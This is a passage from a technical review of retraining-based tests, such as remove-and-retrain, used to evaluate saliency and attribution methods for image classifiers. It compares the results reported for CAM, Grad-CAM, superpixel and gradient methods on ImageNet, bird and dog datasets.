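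The fine-tuned copy may rely on different regions from the original network because it has learned to cope with missing parts. The images in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are also only 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, so their class activation maps have few cells. Zheng and colleagues compared each map only with noisier versions of itself, so their experiment supports the test but doesn't show whether Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad-Squared better locates the regions the network relies on.

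## The remove-and-retrain test and its results for pixel attribution

The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, trains new networks on images with the same kind of damage as the test images, while the newer F-Fidelity fine-tunes one copy of the network. Hooker and colleagues presented ROAR at NeurIPS in 2019. They were surprised to find that several popular pixel attribution methods did worse than random guessing.

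### The procedure

ROAR turns a method's maps into an accuracy figure in six steps:

1. Train a network on the intact photographs.
2. Compute a map for every photograph in both the training set and the test set.
3. In each photograph, rank the pixels by their score and replace the top fraction with the channel mean, a fixed colour made of the average red, green and blue values.
4. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training photographs, starting from random weights.
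5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 five times and average the results.

Hooker and colleagues ran the test with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed. Removing 90% of a 224 × 224 photograph leaves 5,018 pixels. Lower accuracy after retraining counts as better, because it means that the attribution method found the pixels from which a network can learn the class.

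The remove-and-retrain test included two controls that don't use the network. One ranks pixels at random, and the other, a Sobel filter, picks out edges by ranking pixels according to how sharply the brightness changes around them. A method that uses the network's weights should beat both.

### A test case with a known answer

To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, of which only four carry information about the label. Each example has the form

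$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0,$$

where $z$ is the signal, $\eta$ is a disturbance that all 16 inputs share, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise for each input. The list $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places. They fitted a linear model and removed inputs in the correct order of importance, in a random order and in the reverse of the correct order.

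With the reversed order, a good test should show no loss of accuracy until the 12 uninformative inputs are gone, at 75% removal. ROAR showed this pattern, but without retraining, accuracy fell quickly from the start, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one.

There is a catch, though, which a smaller version with three inputs makes visible:

$$x_1 = 0.1z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 0.2z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta .$$

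A model that computes $x_2 - x_3 = 0.2z$ is always right. The third input alone carries no information about the label, but subtracting it cancels the disturbance. If a tester replaces $x_3$ with its average of zero, the model computes $0.2z + \eta$ and is right only about 56% of the time (assuming that $z$ and $\eta$ follow the same normal distribution). A retrained model can compute $x_2 - x_1 = 0.1z$ instead and is always right again.

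The first model did rely on $x_3$, so the fall without retraining isn't just an artefact: the fixed-network test detected that reliance. ROAR correctly shows something different, that the label can be learned without $x_3$. The same thing should happen in the 16-input dataset, where a fitted model will generally give the uninformative inputs some weight to cancel $\eta$. The toy check therefore validates ROAR as a test of where the information is, but not of what the first model used.

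### Why retraining matters on ImageNet

The case for retraining is much stronger on photographs. Hooker and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and it reached 76.68% accuracy on intact images. Its accuracy dropped to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the test images, but networks they trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%.

Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points that the original network lost, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from missing information. A random tenth of the pixels still covers the whole photograph, and because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, those that remain give a rough picture of the scene. A network can learn to interpret such images, but only if its training includes them.

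This also makes the random baseline hard to interpret when the network isn't retrained. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to find important pixels in that test, since removing those pixels reduced accuracy quickly, but removing random pixels did too.

### Results for 18 rankings

The full experiment used ResNet-50 and three datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird photographs, with 47,386 training images). Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings at five fractions, and tried both removing and keeping the top pixels. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The main practical objection to ROAR is the amount of training it requires. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness but notes that researchers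 have applied it at small scale because every measurement needs a full retraining.

The table shows the retrained networks' percentage accuracy after the top 90% of pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are the versions based on plain gradients.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
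| Sobel edges | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three basic methods did worse than random and worse than an edge filter. On Birdsnap, the gap between integrated gradients and random was 22 points. Hooker and colleagues report that the basic methods did no better than random at any fraction of pixels removed, but their figures contain a few small exceptions. For instance, when 10% of the pixels were removed on Birdsnap, accuracy fell further with guided backpropagation (to 58.47%) than with the random ranking (to 60.11%).

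Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. When it was applied to gradients on Birdsnap, the retrained networks still reached 65.02% accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed, almost as high as on intact photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which use the same noisy copies, brought accuracy down to about 10%. The five runs varied far too little to explain differences this large.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later reproduced the poor results for the basic methods on the small images of CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't start to fall until 70% of the pixels were gone.

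Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain why squaring and variance worked so well. They observed that both methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered more widely over the image. Squaring and variance give similar scores when the gradients of the noisy copies average out to nearly zero, but that doesn't explain why either should locate informative pixels. Both can give a pixel a high score just because its gradient is unstable, as in the earlier example of a fluctuating pixel. They may also have done well because the regions they remove are compact, since smooth masks tend to get better ROAR scores whatever they are based on.

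### Pixels with negative scores

The basic methods lose to random guessing partly because of how ROAR ranks pixels. Integrated gradients and plain gradients give some pixels positive scores and others negative ones. If the tester removes the highest-scoring pixels first, the last tenth to remain contains the pixels with the most negative scores, not the least important ones, and these may matter a great deal to the network.

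Hooker and colleagues tested this by squaring the scores before ranking, which has the same effect as ignoring the sign. All three basic methods improved and became slightly better than random. Guided backpropagation improved most, by about 8 points at 90% removal.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that removing the highest-scoring pixels can make negative pixels more informative than they were in the intact images. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs each of two bird species, and a dark cap is visible in 40 photographs of species A and 80 of species B. A photograph with a cap is then twice as likely to show B, so the cap gets a negative score in the maps for A and a positive one in the maps for B. Removing the highest-scoring pixels deletes the cap from the photographs of B but leaves it in those of A. Every bird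 with a visible cap in the altered dataset therefore belongs to species A, and a new network can learn to treat the cap as a sign of A, which it wasn't in the original photographs.

Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that several classes share. They also repeated ROAR on three small datasets, and gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients again did worse than random on all three. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels was 78.62% with the random ranking and 97.02% with integrated gradients.

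The signed maps had an unfair disadvantage on this test, which explains why the basic methods originally did no better than random. But even after squaring removed that disadvantage, the basic methods were much worse than the squared averages. In Hooker and colleagues' figures, squaring raised them only a little above random, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared was more than 50 points better than random on ImageNet.

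### Keeping the top pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with the channel mean. In this test, higher accuracy means a better attribution method. The table compares the two tests on Birdsnap, showing accuracy in per cent with a tenth of the pixels visible. The first column shows keep-and-retrain, which leaves the highest-scoring tenth, and the second shows ROAR, which leaves the lowest-scoring tenth after removing 90%.

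| Ranking | Highest tenth visible | Lowest tenth visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradients | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 65.36 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 55.32 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 55.03 | 9.23 |

For the signed methods, pixels at the two ends of the ranking are almost equally useful, and both groups are far more useful than random pixels. This fits the explanation that negative scores also mark informative pixels, which puts such pixels at both ends of the ranking. These methods score poorly under ROAR because it removes pixels from only one end.

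The keeping test separates the methods much less than the removal test does. Across all the attribution methods on Birdsnap, accuracy ranged from 47.76% to 65.36% with the highest tenth of pixels visible, and from 5.20% to 65.02% with the lowest tenth visible. Hooker and colleagues conclude that keeping is the easier task. If a photograph contains five clues to the species and any one of them is enough, a map passes the keeping test by including a single clue in its top tenth, but it passes the removal test only if all five are among the pixels removed.

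The keeping test also ranks the methods differently from ROAR. Ordinary SmoothGrad does best in the first column and worst in the second. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients, one of the best methods under ROAR, gave 63.25% accuracy when only its top tenth of pixels was visible. That was no better than random pixels, at 63.60%, and plain gradients reached 67.63%. This is probably because a compact tenth shows one part of the object in detail, while scattered pixels show the whole scene roughly. If so, the two tests reward differently shaped regions.

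Cai and colleagues reject the claim that keeping pixels separates methods poorly. They argue that ROAR scores range widely partly because the comparison mixes signed maps, which leave the negative pixels behind, with squared maps, which don't. In their keeping tests, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets, followed by SmoothGrad and then plain gradients, while under ROAR the order changed between datasets.

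They take the agreement between this order and theory as evidence for the keeping test. This evidence is weak, because such a test is meant to find out whether methods with good theoretical properties work in practice. Their set-up may also have helped integrated gradients, since they filled the hidden pixels with the same baseline from which the method starts. Hooker and colleagues started integrated gradients from a black image but filled the hidden pixels with the channel mean.

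### A new network, not the original one

ROAR measures the accuracy of networks trained after the maps were made, rather than that of the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the result is still informative about the original network. If accuracy falls after removal, the removed pixels were very likely useful to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, either those pixels were useless or the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

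The first inference seems reasonable for large falls, since networks with the same architecture and training data probably learn similar things. The second case is more troublesome, because the new network can switch to other evidence, as in the earlier example of the woodpecker's head and wings. A reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper gave the example of digit images with a patch in the corner that reveals the correct label. If the original network relies only on the patch, a faithful map that marks only the patch scores badly, and a less faithful map that also marks the digit scores better.

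This is a serious problem for anyone using maps to find out whether a network has learned the wrong thing, because such a network relies on a small part of the available information. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as mainly an indicator of how well a method identifies the dataset's key features. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, add that the score depends only on the altered images, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the map carried information about the network.

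Redundancy can also hide a good ranking, because accuracy may stay flat until the last of several equivalent features is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore measure accuracy after removing several different fractions of the inputs and look for a sudden drop. They also exclude models that deliberately use only some of their inputs. If two inputs are identical and a model uses only the first, a correct ranking puts the second at the bottom with the useless inputs. Once the first is removed, a retrained model switches to the second, and a random ranking may even do better than the correct one. Recomputing the maps after each retraining would fix this, but it required too much computation at this scale.

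Hooker and colleagues consider this unnecessary for deep networks, which can use all their inputs. But Cai and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't guarantee that a network will use all the relevant features in its data.

Their own test stays closer to the original network. They keep the top pixels, freeze all the feature-extraction layers and retrain only the output layer, so the network can adjust to the damaged images but can't learn to detect new patterns. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the epochs, the test is also about 100 times faster than full retraining. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a smoothed version of integrated gradients did best. Under ROAR, smoothing had made integrated gradients slightly worse on Birdsnap, so how well that method scores seems to depend heavily on the test. The frozen layers still have to process images unlike any they were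 trained on, which remains a difficulty.

### Recent use on small images

Researchers still use ROAR, often on small images to save time. In 2026, Kim and colleagues used it to test Spectral Integrated Gradients, their method that fades in broad shapes before fine detail. They ran the other main tests on ImageNet and on photographs of pets and flowers, but ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32 × 32 pixel images. When they used their method to choose half the pixels for removal, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with any other method they compared.

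That is a strong result within their comparison, but it is hard to compare with earlier ones. Cai and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, and with ordinary integrated gradients their retrained networks still reached 79.54% accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed. The new method may be much better, but differences in network, training or the treatment of negative scores could also contribute to the gap. Its maps are also smoother, which may in itself improve the score. ROAR is not the only evidence for the method. On ImageNet, without retraining, it had a higher insertion-minus-deletion score than ordinary integrated gradients (0.342 against 0.159 with a ResNet-18). Neither result shows how it would perform under retraining on birds or full-size scenes.

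### Methods missing from the original comparison

All the attribution methods in the original experiment give each pixel its own score. Hooker and colleagues chose methods with available code and clear instructions, and the size of the experiment kept them from adding more. They didn't test any CAM-family or superpixel methods, so their results can't rank the three families. Their bird photographs came from Birdsnap, so the accuracies can't be carried over to CUB-200, which is smaller.

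Two reviewers asked for a test of a coarse method such as Grad-CAM. One suspected that ROAR might favour a particular style of map. The other expected a coarse map to do well because, like SmoothGrad-Squared, it might remove whole objects. The conference accepted the paper after a discussion that the editors, in their note to Hooker and colleagues, called extensive and controversial, but the published version does not include the test.

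## Retraining tests that compare class activation maps and superpixels

After Hooker and colleagues' experiment, other researchers retrained classifiers on photographs altered with class activation maps and superpixels. The two most complete comparisons had conflicting results. Hartley and colleagues reported in 2021 that their superpixel method, SWAG, beat Grad-CAM, but Kenny and colleagues found in 2023 that CAM beat their own superpixel method. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups scored their superpixels in very different ways.

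### Training on the region that CAM selects

The paper that introduced CAM included a simple test of this kind. Zhou and colleagues used the 2011 edition of the bird dataset, which has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs. They fitted a linear classifier to pooled features from a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, without retraining the network itself. They used the classifier's weights to compute a CAM for each photograph, then used the CAM to draw a box around the bird. Finally, they cropped the training and test photographs to their boxes, computed new features from the crops and fitted the classifier again.

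Accuracy was 63.0% with whole photographs, 67.8% with CAM crops and 70.5% with boxes drawn by human annotators. The CAM crops therefore achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement from human-drawn boxes.

This has the form of a keeping test, but cropping does more than hide the background. If the software enlarges the crop to the usual input size, the bird covers more pixels and the network can pick up finer detail, which may explain some of the gain. Zhou and colleagues also didn't try crops of the same size from random positions or from another method's maps. Their result shows that CAM finds the bird well enough to help a classifier, but not that it finds the part of the bird that identifies the species.

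### How Kenny and colleagues chose the regions to hide

Kenny and colleagues' experiment grew out of a practical problem. Their system explains a prediction by showing a similar training photograph and marking the part of it that matches the important part of the new image. The marked part should be one that mattered when the network learned from that photograph, so they needed a cut-off for what counts as important. They keep a cell of the map $M$ if

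$$M_{ij} > \frac{\max(M)}{\alpha} .$$

In the two-by-two example from earlier, the CAM was

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ the cut-off is 2, and only the top-left cell passes. With $\alpha = 5$ the cut-off is 0.8, and three cells pass. The last cell never passes, because its value is zero. Setting $\alpha$ to 5 keeps every cell above 20% of the maximum, the threshold that Zhou and colleagues used for their ImageNet boxes.

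The superpixel method follows the same rule with a constant called $\beta$. Here it uses about 30 patches per photograph and scores each by the logit the CNN outputs when shown that patch alone. If $\beta$ is infinite, every patch with a positive logit passes. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since adding the same constant to all class logits would change which patches are positive without changing any probability.

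For each value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$, Kenny and colleagues hid the selected regions in the training images. They then fine-tuned the already trained network on these images for 2,500 iterations, measuring its test accuracy every 50 iterations. They judged a method better if hiding its regions lowered accuracy more. They also tried fine-tuning for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) and saw no notable differences.

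### Were the test images intact?

Kenny and colleagues describe hiding regions only in the training images, and one of their checks suggests that the test images did stay intact. When they hid every training image completely, the network ended up guessing at random after 2,500 iterations, which they take as a sign that it had "unlearned" its features. If they had also hidden every test image completely, the network would have had to guess from the start, and the check could not have shown any unlearning.

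With intact test images, the experiment measures something different from ROAR. Under ROAR the hidden evidence is missing at test time too, so accuracy depends on what remains in the photographs. Here the evidence is visible again, and accuracy depends on whether the network has forgotten how to use it. Forgetting isn't guaranteed. During training, the usual loss function changes the output weight of feature $k$ for class $c$ in proportion to

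$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c} = (P_c - y_c)\,F_k ,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a feature responds only to a woodpecker's red crown. If a mask covers the crown in every training image, $F_k$ is zero, and this weight gets no update. When the crown reappears in a test image, the network may still recognise it. The filters in earlier layers do change, because other features share them, and this can damage the crown feature as a side effect.

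Hiding a region could therefore lower accuracy only slightly even if the region matters a great deal. The check with blank training images also doesn't fully show how much the networks forget, because ResNets scale their activations using running averages, and blank images would distort these averages far more than partly hidden photographs do.

### Results on birds and ImageNet

With $\alpha$ between 3 and 20, hiding CAM's regions had a significantly larger effect than hiding FAM's regions or random ones (p < 0.05). CAM's lead over FAM is expected, since FAM shows only one feature, but the significance level is harder to judge. If the test treated readings taken every 50 iterations as separate observations, it would overstate the certainty, because successive readings from one training run are closely related.

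Superpixels differed most from random regions when Kenny and colleagues hid all the positive ones. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Random regions hidden | All positive superpixels hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 61.55 | 45.86 | 15.69 |
| ImageNet | 68.41 | 65.68 | 2.73 |

On birds, the superpixels clearly contained information that random regions did not. The difference on ImageNet was small considering how much of each photograph was removed. The positive superpixels covered about 66% of the average ImageNet photograph, roughly as much as CAM's region at $\alpha = 5$. A region that large does not give a precise location, so the ImageNet results provide little evidence about which method would find a small detail.

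Redundant objects in ImageNet scenes could explain the small difference, but so could the short training. With batches of 64 images, for example, 2,500 iterations would show the network each bird photograph more than 25 times, but only about an eighth of the ImageNet photographs even once. The network would then have had much less chance to lose what it had learned about ImageNet. If the 20-epoch run included ImageNet, it counts against this explanation.

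The cut-offs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ select different amounts of each image, so these results don't compare CAM with superpixels directly. For a direct comparison, Kenny and colleagues took CAM's region at a given $\alpha$ and selected superpixels, most important first, until these covered a similar area. They then adjusted the CAM and FAM regions to match the superpixels' area exactly.

CAM did best in this comparison, ahead of FAM, Kenny and Keane's own earlier method. FAM and superpixels performed about equally, and all three beat random regions in nearly every test. Kenny and colleagues had also found CAM best when they hid regions without retraining. They recommend CAM with $\alpha = 5$ for their system, but see a use for superpixels on networks that aren't CNNs.

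They advise some caution because the accuracies come from retrained networks. The experiment took about two months on two Nvidia V100 graphics cards, so they used only one architecture per dataset. They didn't test any gradient-based pixel method, and they left out LIME because running it on all of ImageNet with its default settings would have taken more than a year. Their own superpixel method had performed about as well as LIME in the fixed-network test, but its retraining results may not hold for superpixel methods that work differently.

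Finally, fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned from the intact photographs. Hooker and colleagues avoided this by training every network from random weights. Doing so takes a lot of compute on ImageNet and is impractical on CUB-200, which has too few photographs per species to train a large network well.

### SWAG against Grad-CAM and LIME

Hartley and colleagues ran deletion and ROAR on three versions of SWAG, which averages guided gradients within about 300 patches. The versions differ in whether the patches come from the photograph's colours, the gradients or both.

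For deletion, they set pixels to zero in 28 equal steps and recorded the softmax probability after each step. They used VGG16 and ResNet50 on four datasets: ImageNet, CUB-200, Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers. ROAR required too much computation for ImageNet, so they ran it only with ResNet50 on CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs. They used Hooker and colleagues' five removal levels and trained five networks at each. Including the five networks trained on unaltered images, each method required 30 training runs.

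They also chose baselines that suit region-based maps. "Centre" ranks pixels by distance from the middle of the photograph, and "random point" ranks them by distance from a randomly chosen pixel. Both remove one compact disc, as a blob-shaped map would, but neither uses the network. The table shows the area under the curve for ResNet50, where lower is better.

| Method | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, CUB-200 | Deletion, dogs | ROAR, CUB-200 | ROAR, dogs |
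|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.371 | – | – |
| Centre | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.284 | 0.393 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.147 | 0.101 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.342 |
| LIME | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.107 | 0.210 | 0.364 |
| RISE | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.129 | – | – |
| XRAI | 0.137 | 0.063 | 0.117 | – | – |
| SWAG, patches from the image | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.173 | 0.320 |
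| SWAG, patches from both | 0.109 | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.319 |
| SWAG, patches from gradients | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.110 | 0.179 | 0.324 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.231 | 0.435 |

All three versions of SWAG beat both members of the CAM family on both ROAR datasets. On the bird dataset, Grad-CAM improved on the centre baseline by 0.065, while the best version of SWAG improved on it by 0.112. The differences between the three SWAG versions are tiny in comparison.

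This doesn't show that superpixels are better in general, though. LIME was slightly better than Grad-CAM on birds (0.210 against 0.219) but worse on dogs (0.364 against 0.344). XRAI was too slow for the ROAR test, so SWAG and LIME are the only superpixel methods in it.

Guided backpropagation had the best deletion score on every dataset in the table, yet under ROAR it was worse than Grad-CAM on birds and even worse than the centre baseline on dogs. Hartley and colleagues distinguish the regions behind a particular decision, which deletion measures, from all the regions that could influence a decision, which they want ROAR to measure. In their view, the gradients find important pixels but are too precise to cover everything informative. But SWAG uses the same gradients, and averaging them within patches turned one of the worst ROAR scores into the best. The averaging adds no new information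 about the network, so it may help by removing noise or by producing masks of a shape that does well under retraining.

### Controls within the SWAG study

In one of several further deletion tests on ImageNet, Hartley and colleagues kept the patches from the image but replaced the guided gradients with other pixel scores. With ResNet50, the area under the deletion curve was 0.119 for guided backpropagation, 0.188 for Sobel edges, 0.190 for plain gradients and 0.210 for random noise. The patches were the same each time, so SWAG's deletion score doesn't come from patch shape alone. However, plain gradients did no better than an edge filter, so the method depends heavily on guided backpropagation.

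Random noise averaged within patches scored 0.210 and the random point baseline scored 0.303, although neither uses the network. A likely reason is that randomly chosen patches damage every part of the photograph early on, while a disc growing from a random point may start in the background and reach the object late. The gap of 0.093 between these two uninformative maps is four times the 0.023 gap between Grad-CAM and SWAG with patches from the image. Small differences in deletion scores between compact and scattered masks are therefore weak evidence that one method locates the relevant regions better.

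In another test, Hartley and colleagues kept LIME's scoring method but replaced the patches from Quick Shift, its usual segmentation algorithm, with about 50 SLIC patches. The table compares the result with SWAG on the same network.

| Source of the patches | LIME, about 50 patches | SWAG, about 300 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| Image and gradients | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| Gradients | 0.099 | 0.095 |

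When both methods use the same kind of patches, their scores differ by at most 0.007, whereas changing the source of the patches improved LIME by 0.027. At least for deletion, the location of the patch boundaries seems to matter more than whether the scores come from masked copies or from gradients. These results don't show whether the same holds under ROAR, because Hartley and colleagues didn't retrain networks on LIME's maps with the new patches.

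On the flower photographs, the centre baseline scored 0.223 with ResNet50, better than Grad-CAM (0.235) and only slightly worse than LIME (0.218). Photographers tend to put a flower in the middle of the picture, so a map can score well on these images without using any information about the network. The ROAR results don't include a baseline of randomly scattered pixels, which beat several methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiment.

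### Why the two studies disagree

The difference between CAM and Grad-CAM is unlikely to be the reason, since on a ResNet the two maps differ only in scale and clipping. Clipping can still affect ROAR at high removal levels. If more than a tenth of a map's pixels are zero, which pixels make up the last tenth to be kept depends on how the software breaks ties. Kenny and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of $\alpha$ because they hid only values above a positive threshold.

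The superpixel methods differ much more. Removing 10% of a photograph takes about 30 patches if it is divided into 300, and these could cover the beak, the eye and several separate bars on the wing, but it takes only three if the photograph is divided into 30, and each may include a lot of plumage or background that doesn't help to identify the species. The scores also differ, because Kenny and colleagues' method measures how strongly a patch supports the class on its own, while SWAG measures how sensitive the output is to the patch within the whole photograph. A wing bar that means little without the rest of the bird could score low with the first method and high with the second.

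LIME links the studies because Kenny and colleagues' superpixel method performed much like it. Hartley and colleagues found LIME close to Grad-CAM on birds and behind it on dogs. If Kenny and colleagues' method also performs like LIME under retraining, it is unsurprising that CAM beat it. Kenny and colleagues didn't test SWAG, so their result is not evidence about it.

The networks also had different opportunities to adapt to the missing evidence. Hartley and colleagues altered both the training and validation images, so their networks never saw the hidden evidence again. Kenny and colleagues apparently fine-tuned their networks briefly and then tested them on intact photographs. A method that removes nearly all the evidence for a species should do well under ROAR, but in the other procedure, fine-tuning must also make the network forget that evidence. Both groups cite the 2010 report for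 their bird photographs, so the citations don't show whether they used the same edition.

A coarse grid may have hurt Grad-CAM in the SWAG study. On CUB-200, the deletion gap between Grad-CAM and SWAG with patches from the image was 0.037 with ResNet50, which has a 7 × 7 grid. With VGG16, which has a 14 × 14 grid, the gap was 0.009 (0.060 against 0.051). The two networks differ in other ways, but this pattern is consistent with a coarse grid forcing Grad-CAM to include uninformative pixels. The ROAR test used only ResNet50, so it may show Grad-CAM at its weakest.

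Pooling CAM values within SWAG's patches would help to separate these explanations. If CAM then matched SWAG under ROAR, the patches would explain SWAG's advantage. If CAM still did worse, the guided gradients would probably contain information about details that the last layer's grid had blurred.

For bird photographs, SWAG seems to have the best retraining result against the CAM family, while ordinary superpixel methods such as LIME seem to have no consistent advantage over CAM methods. Of the two studies, only Kenny and colleagues' has retraining results for ImageNet, and they favour CAM.

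### Grad-CAM against pixel attribution

Two other papers used ROAR to compare Grad-CAM with pixel attribution. Each also introduced a new method. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from the observation that pixel gradients leave out part of a ReLU network's output. The rest comes from the biases $b$, the constants that the network adds in its layers:

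$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f(x; b)^{\top} x + \nabla_b f(x; b)^{\top} b .$$

In the earlier saturation example, a network can compute $\min(x, 1)$ as $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. At $x = 2$ the gradient at the input is zero, and the whole score of 1 is attributed to the first constant. In a CNN, each filter's bias acts at every position of its feature map, so its contributions also form a map. Srinivas and Fleuret's method, FullGrad, takes the absolute values of these maps from all convolutional layers, rescales them, enlarges them to image size and adds them to a map of gradients multiplied by pixel values. FullGrad thus combines pixel detail with the broader regions of later layers.

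They tested it with a small VGG network on the tiny images of CIFAR-100 and averaged three runs. FullGrad lowered accuracy more than Grad-CAM, plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad-Squared did. SmoothGrad-Squared was one of the strongest methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiment.

This is weak evidence about Grad-CAM on photographs of normal size. ROAR on CIFAR-100 also favoured the noisier Grad-CAM maps in Zheng and colleagues' check. The result also depends on how FullGrad processes its maps. When Srinivas and Fleuret only enlarged the maps, without taking absolute values or rescaling, FullGrad did worse under ROAR but much better at finding the pixels to remove to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. That task needs the sign of each contribution, whereas ROAR scores depend mainly on its size. Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose the processing to suit the purpose, so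 a ROAR score applies to a method together with its processing steps.

The second paper includes full-size bird photographs. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, simplify the network separately for each image before computing gradients. They estimate how much the output would change without neuron $i$ as

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial n_i}\, n_i\right| ,$$

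where $n_i$ is the neuron's activation, and switch off the neurons with the smallest values. Their method, PruneGrad, then computes the pixel gradients of what remains. A variant called PruneGrad-Mid stops at a late layer, adds up the absolute gradients over all feature maps and enlarges the result, so its maps are coarse and smooth like those of Grad-CAM.

Khakzar and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet and on Birdsnap with a ResNet-50. They compared eight methods, using the same five removal levels as Hooker and colleagues, and trained three networks for each combination. On both datasets, Grad-CAM and the two versions of PruneGrad clearly beat plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and two related pixel methods. The Birdsnap result matched a prediction by one of Hooker and colleagues' reviewers that a coarse map would do well.

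However, the comparison that Grad-CAM won didn't include superpixels. It also left out SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done far better than the basic methods on Birdsnap. The result therefore supports Grad-CAM over the basic pixel methods, but not over the best ones.

Only PruneGrad-Mid beat Grad-CAM. Ordinary PruneGrad did not, although its maps are finer and come from the same pruned network. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that enlarging a coarse map helps both Grad-CAM and PruneGrad-Mid, because the smooth mask covers a feature completely. PruneGrad's grainy mask leaves small gaps, and the retrained network can still use the parts of the bird that show through them.

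## How the shape of the removed region affects retraining scores

Khakzar and colleagues suspected that a grainy mask leaves gaps that let a retrained network still recognise the bird. Song and colleagues provide direct evidence for this in the 2026 version of their paper. They ran ROAR on CUB-200 with two masks that don't depend on any network. One removes single pixels at random, and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows a ResNet50's percentage accuracy after retraining.

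| Share of pixels removed | Random single pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Neither mask contains any information about what a network relies on. If the masks came from two attribution methods, ROAR would still rank the rectangle above the single pixels, by 43 points at 50% removal and 57 points at 90%.

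The similarity of neighbouring pixels probably explains much of the gap. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours in the small images of CIFAR-10. A network can therefore estimate a single missing pixel from the ones around it. But when a rectangle removes a bird's wing bar together with its surroundings, the network has no nearby pixels from which to estimate it.

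Location also affects the scores, because a large rectangle always covers the middle of the photograph, where the bird usually is. Song and colleagues don't give the proportions of their rectangles, but a square that covers half of a 224 × 224 photograph is 158 pixels wide and always covers the central 17% of the image. At 90% removal, it always covers the central 80%. Location matters less at 10% removal, where the square is only 71 pixels wide and can miss the middle. The gap is already 10 points there, although the square still covers the central pixel about twice as often as an average pixel.

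### A better score from a less informative map

Song and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, which starts from the data processing inequality. This is a theorem of information theory: if a calculation uses only a signal, its result can't contain more information about the signal's source than the signal did. Here the signal is an attribution map $A$, and its source $Z$ is the trained network together with the attribution method. Suppose someone processes the map into a new one, $\tilde{A}$, for instance by blurring it, without consulting the network or the photograph $X$. Then

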